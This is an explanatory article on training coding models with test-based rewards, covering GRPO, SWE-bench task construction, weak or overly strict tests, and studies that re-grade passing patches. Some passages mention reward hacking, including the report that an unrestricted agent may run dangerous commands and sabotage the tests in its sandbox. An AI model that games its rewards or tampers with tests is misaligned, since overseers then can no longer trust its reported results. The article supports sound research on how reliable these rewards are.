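# The limits of test-based rewards for training AI to write code

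## How tests become a reward

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn to write code in roughly two phases. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents and source code, which teaches it what programs look like. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure changes the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. For code, developers usually compute the reward by running the program against tests. Each test gives the program an input, or calls one of its functions, and compares the result with the correct one. Researchers call a reward verifiable when an automatic check like this sets it, without relying on a person's or model's opinion.

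A training task of this sort consists of a problem statement, an environment for running code, and a test suite, which is all the tests that grade the model's program. The model sees the statement but normally not the tests (called hidden tests), because otherwise it could write a program that just prints the expected answers. Only the tests determine the reward, so if the statement contains a requirement that no test checks, a program that ignores it earns the same reward as one that meets it.

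### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a full-sized training run. Each step used 32 questions from mathematics, coding and other subjects with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, 512 in all, and the 16 differed because it picked each token (a word or fragment of a word) partly at random. For a coding question, a program ran each answer against the question's tests. The trainer compared the 16 results, worked out how far to raise or lower the probability of each answer, and adjusted the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 such steps. To save time, the model wrote the answers for 16 steps in a single batch of 8,192.

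Many current systems train the model as an agent that works through a task over many turns, running commands, reading the output and editing files. Each attempt is much longer, but the training step is otherwise the same. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which describes a pipeline for building coding tasks, allowed up to 200 turns per attempt in its experiments, and the script at the end still returned only pass or fail. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a framework for training coding agents, stores finished attempts and their rewards in a buffer. The trainer takes them from the buffer and sends new weights back to the servers that run the model.

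Each attempt runs in its own sandbox, an isolated machine image that already contains the code and its dependencies. Isolation protects the host from the model's code and gives every attempt the same starting point, so that rewards are comparable. The setup in *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from reinforcement-learning runs, also cuts the sandbox off from the internet so that the agent cannot fetch the fix. It filters the agent's commands too, because an unrestricted agent will try dangerous ones and may sabotage the tests. Running these sandboxes takes a lot of infrastructure. One cluster of DeepSeek's sandbox platform manages hundreds of thousands of them at once, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the service described in *Sandman* (2026) created millions during production training.

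### Competition problems and repository tasks

Competition problems come from programming contests and practice sites such as Codeforces and LeetCode. The model has to write a complete program or function, and each test pairs an input with the output a correct program gives for it. One problem in *DeepSeek-R1* gives a word and a number *k*, and the program must count the stretches of the word that contain each of their letters exactly *k* times, with neighbouring letters no more than two places apart in the alphabet. For the word "igigee" and *k* = 2, the right output is 3 ("igig", "ee" and the whole word). The program can use any method that produces the right output, but speed also matters. The hidden tests for DeepSeek's 17,000 competition problems check performance as well as correctness, and a program that tries every possibility can run out of time on a large input.

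Repository tasks come from real software. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, a user reports a bug or requests a feature in an issue. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code base, and usually adds tests that show the change works. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this history into gradable tasks. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the test files. They then ran each pull request's tests on the old code, and again with the developer's fix. A *fail-to-pass* test fails on the old code and passes on the new, so it detects the fix. A *pass-to-pass* test passes both times and is used to catch a patch (a set of changes to the code) that breaks something else. They discarded every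 pull request that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install and run, which left 2,294 tasks.

The model receives the issue and the old code, writes a patch, and succeeds only if all tests of both types pass. In one task, a user of sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test checks that the same call now returns the right expression. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presents a subset of 500 tasks that human developers had screened, cites this task as a good sample because the test checks for exactly the fix that the issue requests.

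The average task in the original set has 9.1 fail-to-pass tests among about 121 tests, though a few tasks with hundreds of fail-to-pass tests or more raise the average. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of the tasks have at least two, so on the other 60% a single test decides whether the patch solved the problem. They built SWE-bench to measure models, but developers now build training tasks the same way. This method works better for bug fixes than for new features, as *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) notes, because the tests for a feature often depend on code that the pull request introduces.

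### From pass or fail to a change in the weights

Write *C* for the program and (*I*₁, *O*₁), …, (*I*ₘ, *O*ₘ) for the inputs and expected outputs in the suite. The standard reward, in the notation of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, is

$$R(C)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Exec}(C,I_i)=O_i \text{ for every } i=1,\dots,m\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

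where Exec(*C*, *I*) is the output of the program on input *I*. For a repository task the condition becomes "every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes". A program that passes 99 tests out of 100 earns 0, the same as one that does not start. (Some developers give partial credit instead, with mixed results.)

A reward of 1 means little on its own. On an easy task nearly every sample earns it, while on a hard one it marks a rare success, so the trainer needs a baseline to compare against. Proximal policy optimization, an older method, gets the baseline from a second neural network, typically about as large as the model itself, that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the average reward of the other samples for the same task, together with the sample's own, as the baseline. For a group of *G*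 samples with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, each sample gets an *advantage*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight programs and two pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing program gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The training update then raises the probability of the two programs with positive advantages and lowers that of the other six. The same arithmetic for other outcomes:

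| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The update strongly raises a program's probability if it is the only one in its group to pass, and strongly lowers it if it is the only one to fail. Every token of a program receives the program's advantage, so if one wrong line made a program fail, the update pushes down the good lines along with the bad one. The difference between them emerges only over many samples. Two further terms keep the model from changing abruptly. One caps how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and the other penalizes drift away from an earlier copy of the model.

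If all eight programs fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) All advantages are then 0, and the model learns nothing from the task, however much computing the eight attempts used. The same happens when all eight pass. Under GRPO, the model learns only from a *mixed group*, one in which some samples pass and some fail. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports three training runs on ordinary repository tasks in which 2,365 of 3,840 groups, about 62%, were mixed. To waste less computing, *SWE-Universe* had the untrained model attempt the tasks beforehand and removed those that were too hard or too easy for it.

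### Why tests and not a judge

The main alternative is a reward model, a neural network that learns from examples of better and worse answers to score new ones. DeepSeek used reward models for general helpfulness but not for mathematics or code. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that in large runs they had proved open to reward hacking, where the model being trained finds a way to score highly without doing what the task asks, and that retraining them takes a great deal of computing. DeepSeek also limited preference-based rewards to the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

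Running tests does not require holding a model in the memory of expensive graphics processors. It does take time, so DeepSeek schedules it alongside other work to reduce waiting. In a stable environment, the same program gets the same test result every time. A comment praising the code might sway a judge that reads it, but it does not change what the program returns.

Another option is to measure how closely the model's code resembles the reference solution, the program or patch that a human developer wrote. This doesn't require running the code, but two correct programs can look quite different, and one wrong character can break a near-copy. An earlier system, SWE-RL, rewarded textual similarity to the developer's patch. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), the report on an open coding model that used execution results instead, credits execution with fewer shortcuts and better solutions.

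### From CodeRL to the runs of 2025 and 2026

Rewards from execution are older than the current wave of coding agents. According to *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023), a 2022 system called CompCoder rewarded code only for compiling. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rewarded code for passing tests, on a graded scale: −1.0 if the program did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1.0 if it passed them all. It also trained a second network, called a critic, to predict which of these four outcomes a program would have, and used it to give feedback on individual tokens. The *CodeRL* model had 770 million parameters and solved a little over 2% of the problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest problems, with a single attempt at each. GRPO was introduced in 2024 for mathematics,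 with scores from a learned reward model. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* combined it with rule-based checks on the competition problems and another 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub.

After that the task collections grew quickly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 24,667 tasks for its code agent, *GLM-5* (2026) more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, and *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) about 800,000 tasks, which Alibaba's Qwen team made by planting bugs in existing code. Scores also rose. In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench. By early 2026 Qwen3-Max-Thinking resolved 75.3% of the screened subset after reinforcement learning on the tasks of *SWE-Universe*. Test-based rewards account for only part of that rise, because the subset is easier and the models had also improved in many other ways.

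### When the verdict is wrong

A test suite can give the wrong result in two ways. A *false positive* is an incorrect program that passes the tests. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a patch to pandas, a Python library for data analysis, that passed every test even though it ignored `into`, an option the function was supposed to use. A *false negative* is a correct program that fails the tests. One SWE-bench task is based on an issue reporting that the `copy` option of a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, has no effect. The hidden test requires a warning that the option is going away, worded exactly as the developers agreed in the pull request, so a patch that only makes the option work will fail. OpenAI points out that the issue never mentions a warning and that the model cannot see the pull request discussion.

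The pandas case is a gap in *coverage*, the share of the relevant code or behaviour that a suite exercises. The scikit-learn case is a fault in the *test oracle*, whatever determines which output counts as right for a given test input. For a competition problem, the oracle is often a reference solution, whose output on each input becomes the expected answer. For a repository task, it is the expectations a developer wrote into the tests with one particular fix in mind. A bad oracle can also cause false positives if it records a wrong answer as right.

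Developers of repository tasks usually check each task by running its reference solution. DeepSeek accepted an environment for *DeepSeek-V3.2* only if the developer's patch made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. Zhang and colleagues observe that this check shows only that some program can earn the reward, and that the tests may still reject other correct programs or accept wrong ones.

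Two rates describe a test suite's accuracy. The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct programs that it accepts, and the *true-negative rate* is the share of wrong programs that it rejects. The chance that a rewarded program is correct depends on both rates and on how often the model gets the task right. Suppose both rates are 90% and the model writes 1,000 programs. If half are correct, 450 correct and 50 wrong programs pass, so one reward in ten goes to a wrong program. If only 50 are correct, 45 correct and 95 wrong programs pass, so about two rewards in three go to wrong programs. As long as the two rates hold steady from task to task, the share of mistaken rewards is highest on the tasks that the model solves least often.

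## Wrong programs that pass

### What a pass can prove

A test suite checks a program only on the inputs it contains. A program could store the suite's inputs and expected outputs in a table, look up whatever input it gets, and return 0 if the input isn't there. It would pass every test, however many there were, and be useless for anything else. A model normally can't write such a table for hidden tests, but the example shows that passing a finite suite proves nothing about the inputs outside it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic statement of this around 1970, when he said that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. The exception is a program with so few possible inputs that a suite can try them all. A function of two true-or-false values has only four possible inputs, but a function of two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would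 take almost 600 years to test at a billion tests a second.

Passing is still evidence, and a simple model shows how much. Suppose a program gives the wrong output on a fraction *q* of all inputs, and a tester picks *n* inputs independently and at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − *q*, so the program survives the whole suite with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

For *q* = 0.001 and *n* = 100, the wrong program passes about 90% of the time. The tester would need about 3,000 random tests to bring that rate under 5%. Random tests are much better at catching a program that is often wrong. At *q* = 0.1, the program passes 100 tests less than once in 30,000 tries. But it passes a single test 90% of the time, and most SWE-bench tasks have only one test that detects the fix.

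Developers choose their tests rather than drawing them at random. A careful tester tries the empty list, the largest allowed number and other inputs on which programs tend to break, so even a short suite can catch far more wrong programs than the formula predicts. But a developer who has just fixed a bug often tests only the case in the bug report. The model is given the same report, so that case is probably the one it is least likely to get wrong.

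Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem well before language models could fix bugs. Their tools tried many edits to a faulty program and kept one that passed the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of two such tools in which wrong edits that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) cites two studies from 2015. One found that only 11 of 84 passing patches were correct, and the other found that most passing patches were equivalent to deleting the functionality concerned. Language models propose much more sensible code, so those ratios don't apply to them, but weak tests still inflate their scores. In 2023 the EvalPlus project added many more tests to HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python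 exercises. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting fall in pass rates at 15–20%.

### Code that tests run but do not check

Sometimes a wrong patch passes because no test runs the faulty code. In one task from Django, a Python web framework, the developer changed how `escape()` writes special characters and adapted `urlize()`, which reads that output when it turns web addresses into links. A coding agent called Trae changed only `escape()`. The tests checked only `escape()` too, so the patch passed even though `urlize()` was still written for the old format. Li and colleagues generated a test that runs text through both functions and checks the final link, and Trae's patch failed it.

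In other cases a test runs the faulty code, but no assertion (a statement in the test that compares a result with its expected value) checks the part that is wrong. Li and colleagues describe a fix to Django's paginator, which splits a long listing into pages. After the fix, looping over the paginator should produce page objects instead of plain lists. The test converts each item the loop produces into a list and compares the contents, which are the same either way, so three wrong variants that return plain lists pass.

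Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, is easy to compute and exposes code that the tests never run. It cannot expose faults that the tests miss in lines they do run. Even a precise assertion on fully covered code can miss a fault if the input doesn't trigger a wrong result. For example, a function that should square a number might add the number to itself instead. A test that calls it with 2 and expects 4 executes every line and checks the exact result, but the function passes because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4.

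Something very similar happened in another Django task, django-10973, the main example in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Django can start PostgreSQL's command-line program for the user. The task is to do this with Python's `subprocess.run` and pass the database password in the environment variable `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables have to be text, so the developer's patch converts the password with `str(passwd)`. Twenty-five of the patches that coding agents submitted left out this conversion.

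The original test sets the password to "secret" and checks that `PGPASSWORD` is "secret". All 25 patches pass even though they don't convert the password to text, because "secret" is already text. Without that conversion, a numeric password such as 123456 has the wrong type. When Yu, Cao and colleagues added a test with a password that isn't text, all 25 patches failed. Their summary of the task doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a critic could say that the new test requires more than the issue did. Li and colleagues point out that the original test also always starts without a `PGPASSWORD` and assumes that the command succeeds, so it accepts a variant that breaks when the variable already exists.

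### Planting faults to measure a suite

Mutation testing measures how well a suite notices errors more directly than coverage does. The tester plants a small fault in a copy of a correct program, such as a `+` changed to a `-`, and runs the suite on this mutant. The suite catches the mutant if any test fails. A mutant that passes every test is said to survive, and its fault shows the tester what the suite fails to check. The method goes back to a 1978 paper by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward. The share of mutants that a suite catches is its mutation score. This score serves as an estimate of the true-negative rate, but it is only as good as the planted faults' resemblance to the mistakes a model would make. The tester also has to exclude equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program, so no test can or should catch them.

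Li and colleagues applied the method to all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the subset that human developers had screened. They planted faults in each reference patch with 32 standard kinds of edit, and also asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to write subtler wrong versions. The standard edits produced survivors in only 50 tasks, while the model's versions produced them in 380. Across both methods, at least one variant that the filters had classed as wrong passed the tests in 385 tasks, or 77%. More than half of the survivors changed a condition, for example by making a branch of the code unreachable.

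The 77% is probably higher than the true share of suites with a gap that matters. A model did part of the filtering for equivalent mutants, and any it missed would inflate the figure. Li and colleagues produced validated tests that separate a survivor from the reference for only 211 tasks, about 42%. Some of the remaining survivors may be harmless, but the test generator may also have failed to expose real faults.

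They then examined 77 of the affected tasks by hand to see why the wrong variants had passed. In 56% the tests covered too few inputs, as in the password example. In 19% the tests skipped a path through the code that the patch had changed, in 17% the assertions were too weak, and in 8% the test environment was unrealistically clean. Running every changed line would therefore have dealt with the problem in roughly a fifth of these tasks.

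### Re-grading 11,041 passing patches

Yu, Cao and colleagues used coverage and mutation to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. In the first stage of their method, GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes new ones. A second pass loosens tests that depend on details of the reference, such as the exact wording of an error message. The method then uses program slicing to find the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. A coverage tool lists which of these lines the new tests don't run, and GPT-5 writes more tests to reach them.

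In the second stage, GPT-5 writes up to two patches per task, called mutants, that are meant to look plausible and pass the original tests but still be wrong. For a task in which a file reader should accept the marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case, it wrote a patch that accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". Three model judges vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference. The automatic labels matched human labels for 98 of the 100 mutants checked. When a wrong mutant passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes a test to reject it. When a mutant that behaves like the reference fails, GPT-5 relaxes the test responsible.

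They ran the strengthened suites on patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the public leaderboard at the end of 2025. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new ones. The rejected patches came from 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent, Trae with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. The second-place agent, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, fell from 77.40% to 65.40% but moved into first. On average, the 30 agents lost 14.56 percentage points.

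Tests that GPT-5 wrote before any coverage analysis had most of the effect, exposing passing patches as faulty in 190 tasks. The coverage step raised the number to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. This fits the argument that unexecuted lines are the smaller part of the problem.

Of the 100 rejected patches that were sorted by type of error, 47 had wrong logic, 35 fixed only part of the problem, and 18 had other faults, such as wrong types or mishandled boundary cases. A patch to Django's admin pages is an example of wrong logic. The "Save as new" button creates a new record, so it should appear for users with permission to add records. The agent's patch also required permission to change existing records, and no original test tried a user who could only add them. None of the categories covers correct patches that the new tests rejected by mistake, so the counts don't show how often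 that happened.

The new tests were likely to reject some correct patches, because they were written with the reference patch as a guide. Wu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks whose tests required some peculiarity of the reference patch. They corrected these tests before computing the results above. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the count to 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%, so about a tenth of the tasks account for nearly a quarter of the rejections. Wu and colleagues add that 53 in 500 is the share of tasks with flawed tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

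A more difficult benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks in four programming languages, and the best agent in the study scored only 45.89% on it. Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks, and in 97 of them (64.7%), patches that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. This rate and the 50.2% for SWE-bench Verified aren't quite comparable, because the 150 tasks were drawn from those that at least one agent had solved, while the 500 in SWE-bench Verified include tasks with no passing patch to reject. Scores on the sample dropped by an average of 16.46 points, close to the drop on SWE-bench Verified. A developer who builds harder training tasks from pull requests should therefore expect the same kinds of gap in their tests.

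### Why the estimates differ

Four groups have re-examined passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, and their figures are far apart. (The 8.5% for Li and colleagues comes from dividing their count of rejected patches by the number that the ten agents' scores imply.)

| Study | Passing patches examined | Counted as wrong | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 584, all from 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 (15.7%) | New tests, after manual review |
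| Wang and colleagues | 877 from 3 agents | 68 (7.8%) | All of the project's own tests |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | About 97 (11.0%) | Estimate from a manual sample |
| Li and colleagues | About 3,850 from 10 agents | 329 (8.5%) | New tests |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | 2,184 (19.8%) | New tests |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as wrong. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer's pull request changed, so Wang and colleagues first ran all the existing test files in each repository. They found that 68 of the 877 patches had broken something elsewhere. They then built PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to write tests on which a patch and the reference behave differently. It found a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A patch can differ from the reference and still be right, so this is not the share of incorrect patches,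 although Li and colleagues quote it as such.

To estimate how many of these patches were wrong, Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of them. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. In one undecided case, the issue was a crash when saving a matplotlib chart to a file. With the agent's patch, the chart saves, but its drawing canvas is empty when the chart is reloaded. The reference patch keeps the canvas available, and it is unclear from the issue whether this is required. The estimate of 11.0% comes from applying the rate of 22 in 77 to all 260 patches and adding the wrong patches that only the project's own tests had caught. If every undecided patch were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

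The 19.8% from *SWE-ABS* lies between those two figures. Both studies take the expected behaviour from the reference patch, but a test can only pass or fail a patch, so *SWE-ABS* probably rejected some patches that Wang and colleagues would have called undecided. It's impossible to say how many, because the agents also differ.

Estimates of how often wrong patches pass also differ partly because they use different denominators. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests, then reviewed by hand each case in which a passing patch and the reference solution gave different results. They found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified. Their figure of 15.7% is the share of patches on those 26 tasks that were wrong, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The method compares passing patches with the reference, so it can't find inadequate tests on tasks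 that no agent has solved. They found similar gaps in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset that overlaps with Verified. In one Lite task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data, but the test only covered data missing from both inputs at once, and an agent's patch crashed when data was missing from just one.

The number of wrong patches found also depends on how much effort goes into looking for failures. When Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the *UTBoost* tests on their own 11,041 patches, the tests rejected 105, under 1%, while the new suites rejected 2,184. The patches were the same, so the twentyfold gap comes from the tests. Li and colleagues reran the *UTBoost* method with GPT-5-mini and compared it with their own method on patches from ten agents. The *UTBoost* method rejected 129 patches and theirs rejected 329, with only 14 in common. They checked 66 of their 329 by hand and judged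 all 66 wrong. The small overlap suggests that each method finds only some of the faulty patches, although a few of the rejections may be mistakes.

Wu and colleagues observe that extra tests can only reduce the number of patches that pass, and that whether the newly rejected patches are faulty depends on whether the new expected results are right. A count of rejections can therefore miss errors that no new test triggers and include correct patches that an over-strict test rejected. The evidence supports a range of roughly 10% to 20% for these agents on this benchmark better than any single figure.

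The program that reads the test results can also let wrong patches through. SWE-bench extracts the name and result of each test from a text log, and Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that it often misread entries that ran over two lines. In one task it mistook the comment "Regression for #9362" for a test name. Their corrected version of the program changed the list of required tests in 54% of the tasks and exposed 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified that had passed by mistake. The table leaves these patches out because stronger tests would not have helped.

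### Passing the tests and passing review

Tests written after the fact still check a patch's behaviour only on selected inputs. In a March 2026 study, METR, an organization that evaluates AI capabilities, compared test results with what matters in practice, whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks on GitHub, much as they would review any other. The patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For the main analysis, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the automated tests, and METR assumed they would have rejected the rest.

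Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR needed a human baseline. It mixed in 47 patches that the original developers had written and the projects had accepted years before, and it did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers accepted 68% of the developers' patches. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from the maintainers averaged 24 percentage points below their scores from the tests, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

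That half is not a rate of false positives, because a patch rejected for poor quality may still work perfectly well. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch failed to fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied by model, and GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Anthropic models. But style does not explain the whole gap. METR also counted patches that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, and the models' scores were again about half their test scores.

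The study's unusual conditions could have biased the result in either direction. The maintainers could not run tests on the old versions of the code, so they may have missed some bugs. They may also have recognized human patches that their own projects had merged. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments, and METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the objections. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Maintainers' scores seemed to be rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the figures may not hold for models from late 2026.

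## Correct programs that fail

False negatives, the correct programs that a test suite rejects, are harder to demonstrate than false positives. A wrong patch that passes shows that the tests are weak, but a patch that fails may simply be wrong, as Aggarwal and Hu point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026). Somebody has to judge whether the failing patch meets an informally worded request, so much of the evidence comes from engineers who read tasks one at a time.

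### One task from start to finish

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program, pyreverse, that draws class diagrams. In the task pylint-4551, a user reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, which specify what type a value should have. The user gives the example of a class whose constructor takes `a: str = None` and would like the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

A model could fix this in many ways. The developer who fixed it wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. One of the pull request's test files starts by importing `get_annotation`. If the model's patch has no function of that name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file. The patch earns 0 even if it corrects the diagram. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026),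 many valid solutions fail this way.

### Why tests from pull requests are often too strict

The developer had already seen the fix when writing that test, so importing the new helper was sensible. Developers write a pull request's tests to show that one change works and to keep later changes from breaking it, not to grade other people's solutions. They also settle details in discussion without adding them to the issue, as with the wording of the scikit-learn warning described earlier.

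Some tests accept only one solution where the issue allows several. In django-16667, a date field crashes when a request contains a very large year, month or day. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu note that a patch returning the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, describe an astropy issue that asks for an error message saying which columns are missing, but the test accepts only one exact sentence. In pylint-4661, the issue asks for data to go in `~/.local/share`, but the test requires the cache directory. None of the 30 leading agents in Aggarwal and Hu's study solved that task.

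Other tests check behaviour that the task statement doesn't ask for. One pull request to sympy fixed three bugs in `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the task statement describes only one of them. OpenAI found that models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Wang, Xu and He read the issues, pull requests and discussions behind all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and found a mismatch between issue and pull request in 68 of them (13.6%). In 30 tasks the pull request was itself faulty or incomplete, in 22 it did more than the issue required, and in 18 the issue lacked details that came up only in later discussion. Some tasks had more than one of these problems, and not every mismatch makes a correct patch fail. Mismatches were most common among the tasks that no agent on the leaderboard had solved (14 of 34, or 41%), compared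 with 5.7% of those that more than 100 agents had solved.

### Several right answers, one expected output

Many competition problems have more than one right answer. A problem might ask for any valid route through a network, while the test stores only the route that the reference solution found. A grader that compares text will reject every other valid route. It can also reject a decimal number that differs from the stored one only by rounding.

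*ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) used a language model to classify 34,757 Python problems and found exact comparison of outputs unsuitable for 14.57% of them. About four-fifths of these problems allowed several correct outputs, and the rest needed a tolerance for rounding. On these problems, exact comparison rejected 59.01% of known correct solutions. The share of affected problems may be higher in some collections. *CodeElo* (2025) reports 30 in a random sample of 100.

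The usual remedy is a special judge, a small program that checks whether an output satisfies the problem's conditions. For the route problem, it would check that each step follows a real connection. When Zheng and colleagues had four language models write special judges for 27 hard problems, the judges accepted 90.0% to 96.3% of correct programs and rejected 84.2% to 88.5% of wrong ones, depending on the model.

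### Unstable tests, time limits and broken environments

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. It might depend on the order in which Python lists the members of a set, on the time zone, or on a website that is sometimes down. Even rare random failures add up because the program has to pass every test. If each of 121 tests fails at random once in 1,000 runs, the suite rejects a correct program about 11% of the time.

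Developers of training tasks look for flaky tests by running the suite repeatedly. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a training set that includes a task only if three runs give identical results. This rule removed 166 tasks, about 7%, from SWE-Gym, a public collection of repository tasks. It catches the flakiest tests, but a test that fails 5% of the time still gives identical results in 86% of three-run checks. Tests written by AI agents may need closer checking, because *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found signs of non-deterministic behaviour in 5.2% of them, compared with 3.1% of human-written tests.

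A time limit can fail a correct program that is slow. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) sets the limit at three times the reference solution's running time, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. Short limits are riskier because a program takes longer on a machine that is busy with other work. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compared results from the training machines with those from a separate execution service. The results were close with a 10-second limit but diverged rapidly once the limit fell below a second.

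Memory and processor limits also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous limits. Missing software can also make correct patches fail. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) cut off the network and supplied only the packages that the reference patch needs. This setup rejected 6 of 15 patches that had passed before, and all 6 passed once the packages they needed were available.

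Ding and colleagues had picked those tasks because they were likely to show the problem. When they turned off only the network in SWE-Bench Pro, none of the 59 patches this could have affected failed. They also re-ran 1,929 older evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, and rebuilding the machine images changed only 16 results (0.83%). Broken environments therefore seem to be a serious problem for particular tasks but a small one for a well-maintained benchmark as a whole.

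A trainer can at least avoid penalizing the model when an environment crashes. *LEGO-RL* excludes the affected attempts from the update by giving them zero weight. A reward of 0 would count them as failed programs.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to be free of unfair tests. When OpenAI created it in 2024, three developers screened each of 1,699 tasks, and one serious objection was enough to exclude a task. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague problem statements. OpenAI chose the benchmark's 500 tasks from those that remained.

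In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It audited the 138 tasks that its reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

The audit found serious flaws in the tests or the problem statements of 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of one implementation, as in the pylint example. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the statement didn't mention, as in the sympy example. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

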